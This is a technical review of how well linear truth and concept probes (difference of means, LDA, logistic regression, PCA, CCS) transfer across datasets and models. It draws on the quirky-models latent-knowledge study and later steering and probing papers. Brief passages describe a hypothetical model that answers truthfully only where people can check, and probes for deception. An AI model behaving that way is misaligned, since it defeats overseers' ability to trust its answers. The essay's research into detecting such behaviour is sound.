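A truth probe is most useful when nobody can rely on the model's own answers. Such cases are hard to study because researchers seldom know when a model's activations hold a better answer than the one it gives. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues therefore created such cases for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They finetuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contains the name Bob.

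Bob's errors follow fixed rules. In the addition dataset, he accepts a sum if it equals the true sum with its first digit raised by one, so for Bob the model should answer that 24 + 31 = 65 is true and that 24 + 31 = 55 is false. He judges whether a city is in the northern hemisphere by whether its longitude is above zero. These rules don't simply invert the truth, so a direction for Bob's answers is not the negative of the truth direction.

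There are 12 such datasets, five of them arithmetic. The others cover cities, science questions, product reviews, sentence pairs and book authorship. Mallen and colleagues finetuned eight base models (Pythia models from 410M to 12B, plus Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B) on each dataset separately, which makes 96 quirky models. Each model learned both characters in a single finetuning run. The main setup also fixes the prompt wording, so the Alice and Bob prompts for the same question differ only in the name.

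The simplest transfer test fits a probe on Alice's prompts and scores it on Bob's. A second test fits the probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and scores it on the hardest quarter. The most demanding test fits it on Alice's easy questions and scores it on Bob's hard ones, which imitates a situation where people can check only easy answers and the model may be wrong on the rest. Difficulty means a small population for cities, large numbers for arithmetic, and a high average loss across the Pythia models for the science questions, reviews and sentence pairs. The study acknowledges that different measures of difficulty often disagree.

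For Alice, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe trained on her prompts could learn either. Only Bob's prompts separate the two. The earlier calculation for city statements and their negations applies here too. If correctness shifts the activations by t and the coming answer shifts them by o, at right angles to t, then the gap between the classes is t + o for Alice and t − o on questions that Bob gets wrong. A difference of means fitted on Alice points the right way on those questions only if t is longer than o.

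In the middle layers, probes fitted on Alice did go on tracking the truth for Bob. In later layers they sometimes tracked the model's output instead, as one would expect if o grows while the model gets ready to answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the layer by a rule that uses only the source data. They took the earliest layer l for which

AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC of any layer − 0.5)

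For example, if the best layer reaches 0.90 on the source, the rule picks the first layer that reaches 0.88. Different extractors may use different layers, so this compares whole procedures rather than directions taken from the same activations.

### Why the first version and the current one disagree

The study reports how much of a gap each probe closes:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

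The floor is the AUROC of a probe fitted to Bob's own labels using last-layer activations from his prompts. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe fitted to the correct labels using last-layer activations from Alice's prompts. On hard questions, the floor averages 0.53 and the ceiling averages 0.87.

Four of the seven methods use contrast pairs, which the researchers build by appending each of the two possible answers to the prompt and reading the activation at the answer token. The logistic probe and the difference of means use the two activations joined end to end. The PCA-based method, which the study calls CRC, takes the first principal component of the differences between paired activations. CCS, described in the previous section, also needs these pairs.

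The table gives results for the severest test, from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones.

| Extractor | Share recovered | Approximate AUROC | Share on five arithmetic datasets | Share on four other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Difference of means | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| LDA | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Logistic probe on contrast pairs | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
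| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| CCS | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| PCA on contrast-pair differences | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

The AUROCs are derived from the average floor and ceiling. The last two columns are plain averages of the published shares, excluding the datasets on capitals and book authors. Bob's errors in those two datasets were hard for the models to learn, so the floor and ceiling are nearly equal and the shares are meaningless (for book authors they range from −19 to 5). The whole table leaves out city populations because all the easy examples have the same label.

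The overall averages do not show that the ranking depended on the type of dataset. At the last token of the prompt, the difference of means beat the logistic probe by 0.01 to 0.17 on each of the five arithmetic datasets, but the logistic probe won by 0.04 to 0.18 on each of the other four.

This probably explains why the study's main conclusion changed. In the first version, which Mallen and Belrose posted in 2023, the abstract reports that the difference of means generalises best, but the models answered only maths questions. The current version adds the other subjects, and its abstract reports that the logistic probe on contrast pairs is the best method. It recovers 89% of the gap when only the name changes and 75% when the questions are also harder. The older conclusion still holds for arithmetic alone in the newer data, where the difference of means on contrast pairs scores highest, at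 0.79.

The reason arithmetic favours the difference of means is less clear. One possibility is that difficulty changes the text more in arithmetic than elsewhere. The easy sums used to fit a probe all include at least one small number, whereas questions about obscure and famous cities read much alike. Consistent with this, the difference of means transferred better than the logistic probe and LDA when only the difficulty changed, but not when only the name changed.

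Mallen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why the difference of means, Δμ, might transfer well, based on a proof by Belrose. If a linear probe has a lower average loss on the source than the best constant guess, its weight vector w must satisfy w·Δμ > 0 for the usual convex losses, including cross-entropy. If w·Δμ were zero or negative, the positive examples would score no higher on average than the negative ones. Replacing every score with its class average cannot raise the loss, by Jensen's inequality. Moving both class averages to the overall average cannot raise it either, because the positive scores would rise or stay the same and the negative scores would fall or stay the same. Every example would then have the same score, so the probe's loss could not have been lower than that of the best constant guess.

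The difference of means, Δμ, is therefore less than 90° from every useful probe on the source. But the target has a different Δμ, and the two can point in nearly opposite directions even when a single direction works for both, as with the city statements and their negations.

The same probes can also flag prompts on which the model is likely to be untruthful, and the ranking of methods changes again on this task. The researchers collected a probe's outputs from all layers into one vector, fitted a Gaussian distribution to these vectors on Alice's easy questions, and measured how far each new example lay from it. LDA, the weakest of the supervised methods at recovering the truth, tied for first at telling Bob's hard questions from Alice's, with an AUROC of 0.95. The difference of means reached 0.93, and the lowest score was 0.90, so the ranking matters little here.

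The main limit of the design is that the errors are artificial and marked by a name. Finetuning may also have overwritten some of the models' natural circuitry, although most of the experiments used LoRA, which changes the weights only slightly. Mallen and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a model never relies on the truth and gives true answers only where people can check. Training on trusted examples would not help distinguish this behavior from reliance on the truth, and the experiments do not cover this case.

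### Eighteen datasets and one model

*How well do truth probes generalise?*, a 2024 post by the user mishajw on the forum LessWrong, varies the subject matter far more. It tests eight extractors on one 2023 model, Llama-2-13b-chat.

| Extractor | Needs labels | Uses question groups | What it computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Yes | No | Gap between the class means |
| LDA | Yes | No | The same gap, corrected for covariance |
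| Logistic probe | Yes | No | Weights of a logistic regression |
| Grouped logistic probe | Yes | Yes | The same, after subtracting each question's mean activation |
| PCA | No | No | First principal component of all activations |
| Grouped PCA | No | Yes | The same, after subtracting each question's mean activation |
| Linear artificial tomography | No | No | First principal component of differences between random pairs of activations |
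| CCS | No | Yes | A direction along which opposite answers get opposite scores |

A group here is the set of possible answers to one question.

The 18 datasets come from three earlier papers. Eight are two-choice tasks from the paper that introduced CCS: sentiment (imdb, amazon_polarity), topic (ag_news, dbpedia_14), entailment (rte), cause and effect (copa), yes-or-no questions (boolq) and physical common sense (piqa). Five are multiple-choice exams or quizzes from a 2023 paper on representation engineering (openbook_qa, common_sense_qa, race, arc_challenge, arc_easy), with a suffix about the answer's plausibility. The last five are based on Marks and Tegmark's statements. For most tasks, "truth" means that the answer at the end of the prompt is correct.

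mishajw trained a probe for every combination of extractor, dataset and layer, using ten of the model's 40 layers and 400 questions per dataset. That makes 1,440 probes, each tested on all 18 datasets. Since some datasets are harder than others, the post reports recovered accuracy:

recovered accuracy = accuracy of the transferred probe / accuracy of the best probe trained on the target itself

mishajw trained every extractor at every layer on the target's own training questions, chose the best on validation questions, and used its accuracy on the test questions as the denominator. Ratios above 1 count as 1.

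Unlike AUROC, this measure has no fixed chance level, and it makes weak probes look better on hard targets. If the best home-trained probe reaches 95% accuracy, a transferred probe with 76% accuracy recovers 80% of that, and guessing between two answers recovers 53%. On a harder target, where the best home-trained probe reaches only 65%, guessing would recover 77%. A reader raised a related concern under the post, and mishajw replied that the home-trained accuracies had looked sensible, but the post does not list them.

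For 16 of the 18 datasets, a probe counts as correct if it gives the true answer a higher score than the false answer to the same question. If the two activations are m + a and m − a, where m is their average, a probe with direction w compares w·(m + a) with w·(m − a), and w·m cancels. Anything that varies between questions but not between the answers to one question, such as topic or length, therefore doesn't affect the comparison. LDA is good at cancelling this kind of noise, so this scoring removes part of its advantage. The quirky-model experiments compare answers to different questions, so irrelevant variation along a direction lowers its score more.

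Of the probes from layer 13 upwards, 36% recovered more than 80% of the accuracy. The best probe, a difference of means from layer 21 trained on dbpedia_14, recovered 92.8% on average. Because it was the best of 1,440 candidates, its score is weak evidence about its extractor, and mishajw found that changing the extractor, the layer or the dataset one at a time had little effect on that score.

The extractors also differed little when averaged over layers and training datasets, though supervised methods did somewhat better than unsupervised ones. These averages include the early layers, where probes performed poorly whatever the extractor, so they understate the differences in layers where probes work well. Subtracting each question's mean improved PCA significantly, for reasons the next section explains, but helped the logistic probe less.

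LDA transferred much worse than the other supervised methods. mishajw suspected a bug, but the code called a standard library, and LDA did well on held-out questions from its own training dataset. A co-author of *The Geometry of Truth* replied that they had also seen LDA beat the difference of means on the training dataset but do worse than it on other datasets. The covariance may not carry over to the target, as in the earlier worked example, and 400 questions are very few for estimating the covariance of activations with 5,120 dimensions. In the quirky-model experiments, where a dataset could supply up to 4,000 training examples, LDA was also the weakest supervised method, but by a smaller margin.

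The training dataset made a more visible difference. Probes trained on the eight two-choice tasks generally transferred better than the others. Probes also transferred well between datasets from the same paper, which suggests that the format of the prompt matters as well as its subject. For example, the two-choice tasks and Marks and Tegmark's statements become true or false at a particular final token, and the suffix in the multiple-choice prompts moves that token. But the best training set was one of Marks and Tegmark's, in which each statement joins two claims about cities with "and". It did far better than their other four, and neither mishajw nor the commenters could fully explain why.

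Part of the answer may be that mishajw merged the statements about cities, translations and numbers with their negations but left the "and" and "or" statements unchanged. The *Geometry of Truth* author commented that training on negations as well helps transfer to other negations but usually makes transfer to plain statements a little worse. This fits the sum from the previous section, because adding the negations cancels the association f, which is a useful cue when the target contains only plain statements.

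In the quirky models, the recovered share also varies more between datasets than between extractors. If we again leave out capitals and book authors, the logistic probe's share ranges from 0.43 on the science questions to 0.90 on hemispheres, while the overall averages of the three supervised extractors at the same token range from 0.60 to 0.69. Some of the spread between datasets is noise, since the floor and ceiling are only 0.08 apart on the science questions.

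To check that the probes did more than recognise likely text, mishajw also scored them on TruthfulQA, whose false answers are often common misconceptions. By this test, 94.6% of the probes that recovered over 80% of the accuracy picked up something beyond likelihood, although many did worse than asking the model with a suitable prompt. Mishajw concludes that there is evidence for a general notion of truth in Llama-2-13b-chat. This is a reasonable conclusion, but it covers only one model and comes from a forum post that was not peer reviewed. The 2025 study of sixteen models mentioned earlier gives a much less favourable account of how well common probing methods transfer. Model size may also matter, since *Geometry of Truth* reports better transfer in larger Llama-2 models, and more capable base models also did better in the quirky-model experiments.

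### What moves an extractor up or down

Labels helped on average in both studies, but on the addition dataset, PCA on contrast-pair differences recovered 0.92 of the gap, more than any supervised method. The two unsupervised methods also rarely switched to tracking the model's output in late layers. Their scores on the source predicted their transfer scores well, and more reliably than was the case for supervised probes.

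Unsupervised methods can be fitted on questions that nobody can label, which is the usual argument for using them. Mallen and colleagues tested this argument by fitting them on all examples, including Bob's and the hard ones. On Bob's hard questions, the share recovered fell from 0.54 to 0.36 for PCA on contrast pairs and from 0.54 to 0.15 for CCS. In many of the extra examples, the truth differs from the answer the model is about to give, and there are no labels to determine which of the two the method tracks.

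Pairing matters most for PCA. It doesn't change the difference of means, provided each question contributes one true and one false answer, because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means. The improvement in the quirky models, from 0.69 to 0.72 for the difference of means and from 0.68 to 0.75 for the logistic probe, must therefore come from something else. The versions that use pairs read a different token and receive two activations instead of one. The finetuning data never included text after the answer, so Mallen and colleagues advise caution about all their results on contrast pairs.

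The whole ranking can change depending on how varied the wording is. For Mistral 7B, the study repeated the most severe test with at least ten prompt templates per dataset instead of one, and then with varied text inside a standard frame that ends by asking whether the statement is factually correct.

| Extractor, Mistral 7B | One template | Mixed templates | Mixed text in a standard frame |
|---|---|---|---|
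| Logistic probe | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Difference of means | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| LDA | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Logistic probe on contrast pairs | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| CCS | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.52 |
| PCA on contrast-pair differences | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

With mixed templates the unsupervised methods recover almost nothing, presumably because the differences within a pair now vary with the template as well as with the truth. The standard frame largely restores them. The logistic probe on contrast pairs ranks first or joint first in two of the columns, but below both versions of the difference of means in the last. The plain difference of means hardly changes across the columns, which would make it a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know how varied the target's wording will be. These results come from a single model,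 though, and in another check the difference of means was less stable than the logistic probe. When the researchers finetuned all the weights instead of using LoRA, its average share over seven base models fell from 0.68 to 0.57, while the logistic probe's fell only from 0.68 to 0.63.

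## Why principal component analysis can score near chance

PCA's results varied the most in the experiments on truth. It beat every supervised method on addition problems but recovered almost nothing with mixed prompt templates. This variation is unsurprising because the direction of largest variance depends heavily on the input, and papers call at least four procedures with different inputs "PCA".

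### How much variance the concept must add

When a dataset has equally many positive and negative examples, the covariance of the pooled activations is Σ + ΔμΔμᵀ/4. Suppose one axis carries the concept and another carries a nuisance such as text length, with no correlation between them. The class means lie s apart along the concept axis and coincide along the nuisance axis. Within each class, the variance is σ_c² along the concept axis and σ_n² along the nuisance axis. Pooling the classes adds s²/4 to the variance along the concept axis, so PCA returns that axis only if

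σ_c² + s²/4 > σ_n²

Suppose the nuisance variance is 25, the within-class variance along the concept axis is 1, and the class means are 4 apart along that axis. Difference of means returns the concept axis, where d′ is 4 and the AUROC is 0.998. PCA returns the nuisance axis, because its variance of 25 exceeds the total variance of 1 + 16/4 = 5 along the concept axis. The two classes have the same distribution along the nuisance axis, so the AUROC there is 0.5.

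PCA switches to the concept axis only if the separation exceeds 2√(25 − 1), or about 9.8. At that distance, a threshold halfway between the classes misclassifies roughly one example in two million, so the difference of means is already nearly perfect at separations well below what PCA needs. The required separation is larger when the classes are unequal in size. If only one example in ten has the concept, the factor of 1/4 becomes 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the separation has to exceed 16.3.

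Real activations rarely separate the concept and nuisance axes this cleanly, so PCA tends to score near chance rather than exactly at chance. If the positive texts also differ from the negative texts by 1 along the nuisance axis, which is a fifth of the standard deviation on that axis, the first component tilts about 3° towards the concept and its AUROC rises to 0.57. Most of that rise comes from the difference along the nuisance axis.

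In this example the concept is the second component, so a researcher who kept both components and fitted a classifier to them would recover it. But researchers by convention take the first component as the concept direction, and only one of thousands of dimensions has to vary more than the concept to displace it. The result also depends on how each coordinate is scaled. Rescaling every coordinate to a variance of one, a common preprocessing step, would leave the two axes in the example tied. LDA gives the same scores before and after this rescaling, provided that its covariance matrix has an inverse and the researcher adds no regularisation.

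### Four procedures called PCA

Some papers run PCA on differences between random pairs of activations instead of on the pooled activations. If the two members of a pair are independent draws from the same data, their difference has mean zero and twice the pooled covariance. Doubling a covariance matrix doesn't change which direction has the largest variance, so the first component is the same, apart from sampling noise. Linear artificial tomography, one of the eight extractors in the LessWrong comparison, uses such differences, so it should return nearly the same direction as plain PCA, and the two provide little independent evidence.

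Contrast pairs are more useful because the two texts in a pair share most of their nuisance. Write d = h₊ − h₋ for the activation of the text with the concept minus that of its partner. The average of d is Δμ, the difference of means. What PCA finds now depends on whether the researcher subtracts this average first. Centring is part of the usual definition of PCA, but here it removes the quantity of interest. What remains is cov(d), which describes only how the pairs deviate from the average shift. Without centring, PCA works on the second moment

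E[ddᵀ] = cov(d) + ΔμΔμᵀ

The first component then approaches the difference of means when ‖Δμ‖² is much larger than any variance in cov(d).

Reversing a random half of the pairs has the same effect. The signed differences average to zero, so centring removes nothing, and their covariance is again cov(d) + ΔμΔμᵀ.

The table applies this to the earlier numbers under two assumptions. The first is that the nuisance has a correlation of 0.9 between the two texts of a contrast pair, which cuts its variance in the differences from 50 to 5. The second is that the within-class noise along the concept axis is independent between the two texts.

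| Input to PCA | Variance along concept | Variance along nuisance | AUROC of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled activations | 5 | 25 | 0.5 |
| Differences of random pairs | 10 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Differences of contrast pairs, centred | 2 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Differences of contrast pairs, uncentred or randomly signed | 18 | 5 | 0.998 |

In the last row, the concept's 18 is a mean square about zero, not a variance. Pairing alone does not help PCA find the concept if centring then discards the shift. Random signs alone are not enough either, because if the nuisance were uncorrelated within pairs, its variance would be 50, against 18 for the concept. The concept's value is larger only if the nuisance's within-pair correlation exceeds 0.64.

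The same algebra explains why subtracting each question's mean activation improved PCA so much in the LessWrong comparison. For a question with one true and one false answer, that mean lies halfway between the two activations. Subtracting it leaves +d/2 for the true answer and −d/2 for the false one. Pooled over all questions, these vectors have mean zero and covariance

(cov(d) + ΔμΔμᵀ)/4

Grouped PCA is thus the same as uncentred PCA. The subtraction removes what the answers to one question share, such as the question's topic, and keeps the whole shift from false to true.

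Centring can even help when the pairs are ordered by something other than the concept. In the quirky-model experiments, a researcher without labels can, for example, subtract the activation for "no" from the activation for "yes" without knowing which answer is correct. The difference contains a constant due to the words themselves, plus Δμ when "yes" is correct or minus Δμ when "no" is. Centring removes the constant and, if the two answers are correct equally often, leaves the Δμ term unchanged. With mixed templates, the effect of the words varies between templates, so centring can no longer remove it, which is consistent with the collapse in those experiments.

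### A constant shift, and what centring does to it

The effect of centring is plainest in an idealised case from Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*. Every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same vector v*:

h₊ = h₋ + v*

The mean of the differences is exactly v*. The first principal component of the centred differences is undefined because the differences are identical and so have no variance. The first component of the pooled activations follows whatever else varies, and is nearly perpendicular to v* in the example that Im and Li plot. A logistic classifier gives a vector that points close to v* but is much shorter with the scaling they use.

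PCA fails on the differences only because they are centred. Without centring, their second moment is v*v*ᵀ, whose only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is v*, so PCA recovers the right direction up to sign and length. Im and Li's example is therefore a good argument against centred PCA on contrast pairs, but not against uncentred PCA.

They also prove that the mean of differences is optimal in general. Their measure is the average squared distance between a positive activation and its shifted partner, which splits into two terms:

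E‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖² = E‖d − Δμ‖² + ‖Δμ − v‖²

The first term does not depend on v, and the second is zero when v = Δμ. This holds for any set of pairs, so if the pairs have a confound, the optimal vector contains it too. The theorem concerns closeness in activation space, so it doesn't imply that the mean of differences gives the best AUROC on another dataset or changes the model's behaviour most.

Im and Li steered a 7B Llama chat model from 2023 towards seven behaviours, such as refusing requests or accepting correction, and measured the probability of the matching answer to two-choice questions. Averaged over the seven behaviours, this probability was 71% for the mean of differences, 56% for the classifier, and 53% for both PCA of differences and PCA of activations. The two PCA methods agree suspiciously well, to within half a point on every behaviour, so the results may be weaker confirmation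 than they look. Im and Li scaled the PCA vectors to length one and multiplied them by at most 3, but kept the mean of differences at its natural length. If that length is much greater, the PCA vectors may barely have affected the model, whatever their direction.

A plot of the activations for one behaviour, acceptance of correction, gives more direct evidence. The positive and negative activations separate along the mean of differences and along the classifier's direction. They overlap along the PCA directions and differ mainly at right angles to them. The variance condition predicts this pattern, but the plot covers only one behaviour in an old model.

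### Pairs that differ in more than the concept

Differences within real pairs are less uniform than a constant shift, as Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*. They looked for a direction that separates correct programs from faulty ones. Each pair contains a benchmark's own solution and a model's failed attempt at the same task, and the two programs can differ in length, variable names and algorithm as well as in correctness. For PCA, they centred the differences, took the first component, and set its sign by majority vote over labelled examples.

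They describe the choice of extractor as a trade-off. PCA loses the signal if length or formatting dominates the differences. The difference of means always keeps the signal, but mixes it with every other property that differs systematically between correct and faulty programs.

The difference of means did better than PCA on average on both benchmarks. The task was to pick the correct program out of four candidates, so random guessing would give 25% accuracy. When the directions came from the same benchmark as the test, the difference of means averaged 56.7% on BigCodeBench, whose tasks call external libraries, and 52.8% on HumanEval, a set of shorter problems. The published averages over both methods imply about 47% for PCA on each benchmark.

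PCA was thus worse but far from chance, which is surprising if centring removes the average shift. One possible reason is that faults vary in severity. If a badly broken program moves the activation further than a subtly wrong one, the differences vary in length along the correctness direction, so some variance along that direction remains after centring. The order within each pair may also have been random, in which case centring would remove little of the shift. Alternatively, the direction might track something that only correlates with correctness.

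In a second experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues removed most of the incidental differences by planting one small fault in a correct program, such as by replacing a plus with a minus. If the variance account is right, PCA should do better on these pairs, because little besides the fault is left to dominate the differences. On held-out pairs of this kind from BigCodeBench, PCA scored 81.4%, close to the 83.3% for the difference of means. On HumanEval, PCA scored 65.1% and the difference of means scored 71.6%, a gap about as wide as with the original pairs. The evidence for the variance account is therefore mixed.

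On the original task of ranking independently written BigCodeBench candidates, PCA fell to 20.0% and the difference of means to 19.6%, both below chance. When two extractors agree on very clean pairs, it may be only because both found whatever distinguishes those pairs.

### Removing the nuisance before PCA

Another remedy is to hold the nuisance fixed. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on synthetic sequences, such as the rolls of one of three biased dice. The model has to work out from the sequence which die it is. Given a long enough sequence, a middle-layer activation is approximately a sum:

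h ≈ μ + θ_task + ν_token

Here μ is the overall mean at that position, θ_task depends on which die produced the sequence, and ν_token depends on the last roll. If task and token vary independently, the covariance of the pooled activations is cov(θ) + cov(ν), and PCA may return a direction that encodes the last roll. Among activations where the last roll was a four, for example, ν is constant, so only the differences between dice remain. Yan and colleagues state that, under this additive structure, PCA conditioned on the current token recovers the same task vectors as class means, LDA and linear probes.

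The structure held well in most layers of the models. At the end of the sequence, the task and current token together left at most 8.4% of the variance unexplained. The structure broke down in the last layers of a model trained on Markov chains, where each token depends on the one before. In the final layer, just over half of the variance that task and token explained came from their interaction. The effect of the task on the activation there depends on the current token, so a direction found by holding one token fixed may not work for another.

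Three task vectors that sum to zero lie in a plane, and PCA finds that plane but not where each task vector lies in it. Those positions matter for steering. When Yan and colleagues replaced the task part of an activation with a chosen mixture of the three vectors, the outputs were within a KL divergence of 0.06 of those expected from the mixture. When they relabelled the vectors or rotated them within the same plane, the divergence was 0.14 to 0.20.

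Many experiments on language models condition on the token without calling it that. Marks and Tegmark, for instance, recorded each activation at the full stop of a statement, so the identity of the current token added no variance. Topic and wording still vary, but averaging can reduce their share of the variance.

Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, used averages to find an axis for emotional valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant. They wrote a short story for each of nine emotional categories, such as anger, joy or neutral, and had a language model paraphrase each story 50 times. They averaged Qwen3-4B's last-token activations over each story's paraphrases, then applied PCA to the nine averages. Averaging over 50 paraphrases divides any variance that is independent across paraphrases by 50, so a nuisance variance of 25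 would shrink to 0.5. Differences between the stories remain, but the researchers had chosen the stories to differ in emotion.

The first principal component accounted for 41% to 58% of the variance among the nine averages, depending on the model. With its sign set so that the joy story scores positive, the component from Qwen3-4B separated positive from negative film reviews in SST-2, a standard sentiment benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.832. The AUROC averaged 0.740 with one paraphrase per story instead of 50. Replacing the stories' content words with invented ones lowered it to about 0.52, so the component depends on the stories' meaning and not on their grammar.

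Radwan and colleagues show that PCA can produce a direction that transfers from a few stories to real reviews, but it is doubtful that this direction does as well as a trained probe. They report that it scored within 0.005 of a logistic regression trained on 5,000 labelled reviews, which scored 0.837. But elsewhere they report 0.909 and 0.951 for logistic regression on the same benchmark. They also grouped the activations by emotion before applying PCA, which uses labels of a kind, so the result is weak evidence of how PCA performs on unlabelled data.

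The recipe also works poorly for some concepts. An axis for arousal (calm to excited) scored near chance on all the text benchmarks, and an axis for toxicity reached only 0.59 on real online comments. Radwan and colleagues suggest that toxicity may span several directions, or that the generated toxic stories may have been too mild to resemble the comments.

### The sign, and why random directions can beat 0.5

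PCA can score near chance on average even when it separates the classes well, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. Suppose the first component has an AUROC of 0.95 on each of ten datasets when its sign is chosen correctly. If the software picks the sign at random, about half of the scores will be 0.95 and half 0.05, so the average will be near 0.5. The average would also be near 0.5 if PCA had returned an axis unrelated to the classes every time. Readers can distinguish the two cases from the individual scores but not from a table of averages.

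Setting the sign with labels from the source dataset avoids this, but the sign can still be wrong on the target, whichever extractor is used. In the code experiments, some directions fitted on synthetic tasks chose the correct BigCodeBench program less than 10% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The lowest accuracy was 9.6% for PCA and 9.5% for the difference of means.

Other studies choose the sign on the target itself and report the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC. This score cannot fall below 0.5, so even a random direction scores above 0.5 on average. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, has reported above-chance results for random probes. The size of this effect depends on how much of the variation in the test data comes from the concept.

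Take a test in which a direction w has to score the positive member of each contrast pair above the negative one. It succeeds on a pair when w·d is positive. Draw the coordinates of w independently from a standard normal distribution. The average of w·d over the pairs is w·Δμ, which is itself normal with a standard deviation of ‖Δμ‖. If the differences vary in many dimensions, the standard deviation of w·d across pairs is close to √(tr cov(d)), where tr cov(d) is the sum of the variances in all dimensions. Call the ratio of the two

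r = ‖Δμ‖ / √(tr cov(d))

For Gaussian differences, a random direction then ranks a share Φ(rz) of the pairs correctly, where z is a standard normal number. Averaged over all directions, this is 0.5, because positive and negative z are equally likely. If the researcher flips every direction that scores below 0.5, the average becomes

1/2 + arctan(r)/π

Random directions average only 0.53 when the shift is small compared with the other differences, say r = 0.1. They average 0.75 at r = 1, where the shift accounts for half of the mean square of the differences, and 0.90 at r = 3. The formula also gives the average AUROC for unpaired texts if r is ‖Δμ‖ divided by √(2 tr Σ).

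In Im and Li's constant-shift case, cov(d) is zero and r is infinite. Any direction not exactly perpendicular to v* then ranks every pair correctly, once its sign is right. Even the nuisance component that PCA returns, which is nearly perpendicular to v*, would get a perfect score. A pairwise test on near-identical texts can therefore give a poor extractor an excellent score. The effect mostly disappears on single texts with much unrelated variation, and Radwan and colleagues report a score of about 0.51 for random directions on SST-2. Scoring random directions on the same test data, with the same rule for choosing the sign, gives a useful baseline.

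### What a score on the wrong concept says

The choice of sign also matters for interpreting another result from the valence study. Radwan and colleagues applied their recipe to 20 further concepts, including fear, sarcasm, urgency and politeness, using nine new stories and a separate first component for each concept. They scored every component on held-out stories for every concept, each time using whichever sign scored higher. The components averaged an AUROC of 0.97 on their own concepts, where 17 of the 20 reached at least 0.95, and 0.83 on the other 19 concepts.

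Radwan and colleagues interpret the gap between these averages as evidence that the recipe finds directions specific to each concept, rather than one general axis of emotion. The gap does show that the 20 directions are not interchangeable, but 0.83 is high for a direction that is supposed to represent a different concept. If the scores are Gaussian, 0.97 corresponds to a d′ of about 2.7 and 0.83 to about 1.35. By this rough measure, a component separates the poles of an unrelated concept about half as well as those of its own.

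Choosing the better sign explains some of this, though probably not all. For random directions to average 0.83, the difference between the two poles would have to account for nearly 60% of all variance in the test stories, which is possible for stories written to contrast, but high. More likely, the 20 directions share something, perhaps valence itself or a pattern in how the model wrote the stories, such as making one pole more vivid than the other.

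The scores also vary widely with the concept being tested. Components for other concepts separated urgent from non-urgent stories with an average AUROC of 0.97, which matches the typical component's score on its own concept. The average was 0.67 for sarcasm and 0.65 for specificity (specific versus vague writing). A researcher who tested a fear direction only on urgency would have reported nearly perfect transfer, and could have concluded that the model represents fear and urgency as one concept.

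Radwan and colleagues removed part of the overlap by subtracting the politeness direction from the happiness direction. The score on politeness fell from 0.793 to 0.560, while the score on happiness rose from 0.912 to 0.988. The first component for happiness had evidently included some politeness that did not help identify happiness. Averaging over paraphrases could not have removed it, because averaging preserves any property that varies with the concept from story to story.

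## Recent transfer tests: where extractors agree and where they part

Three studies from 2026 test directions on data that is progressively less like the data used to extract them. The mildest test uses new examples from the same corpus, and the extractors usually agree to within about a percentage point. A harder test transfers directions between Twitter and Reddit questions, where different extractors reach similar AUROCs but rank different questions highest. The hardest test applies a probe trained on role-played lies to other kinds of deception, and the probe's success depends heavily on which part of the activation it uses.

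### New examples from the same corpus

Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, tracked the difference-of-means direction across the layers of 29 models. He divided each model's layers into spans, each around a local peak in how well the two classes separate. The directions at the start and end of a span had an average cosine of only 0.29. By contrast, two directions computed at the same layer from separate halves of the data had a cosine of about 0.97 in most of the models he checked. Henry therefore compared the extractors at the same layer.

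The comparison covers 17 concepts, such as urgency, sarcasm and causation, in six base models, for 102 combinations of concept and model. The models date from 2024 or earlier and have one to three billion parameters. For each concept, Henry used 250 contrast pairs of paragraphs written by larger language models. He fitted each extractor on 200 pairs and tested it on the other 50. He kept both texts of a pair on the same side of the split because a trained probe could otherwise do well on a test paragraph just because it had been trained on a nearly identical one.

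The difference of means had a mean AUROC of 0.965, LDA 0.997 and the logistic probe 0.998. The median gain over the difference of means was only 0.008 for both LDA and the logistic probe, because most of the advantage comes from a minority of cases. LDA added 0.002 in the 54 combinations where the difference of means reached 0.99, and 0.117 in the 22 where it fell below 0.95. These 22 account for about four fifths of LDA's total advantage.

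The hard combinations mostly involve deception, threat severity, causation and authorisation. On the last three, the logistic probe did at least as well as its average over all concepts, so the activations did contain a direction that separates the classes, but the difference of means missed it.

Deception was hard for both extractors, at 0.880 for the difference of means and 0.976 for the logistic probe. Henry suspects the texts are the cause, and has some reason to, since about 72% of the pairs for another concept had reversed labels in an earlier version of the corpus. Human raters also accepted only about 63% of the deception pairs, because the negative texts often express the opposite of deception and not just its absence. But causation was not hard for the logistic probe, even though its pairs have the same flaw.

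The difference of means uses the same labels as the other two extractors, because it needs to know which text in each pair expresses the concept. Henry therefore misleads by calling it "unsupervised" and concluding that it recovers about 97% of a trained probe's performance where labels are unavailable. The 97% is also a ratio of AUROCs, which are 0.5 at chance. Measured from chance, the difference of means recovers about 93%.

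### Counting wins at the ceiling

The difference looks much more decisive when counted by wins. LDA beat the difference of means in 82 of the 102 combinations, tied in 15 and lost in five. The logistic probe won 84 and tied 17.

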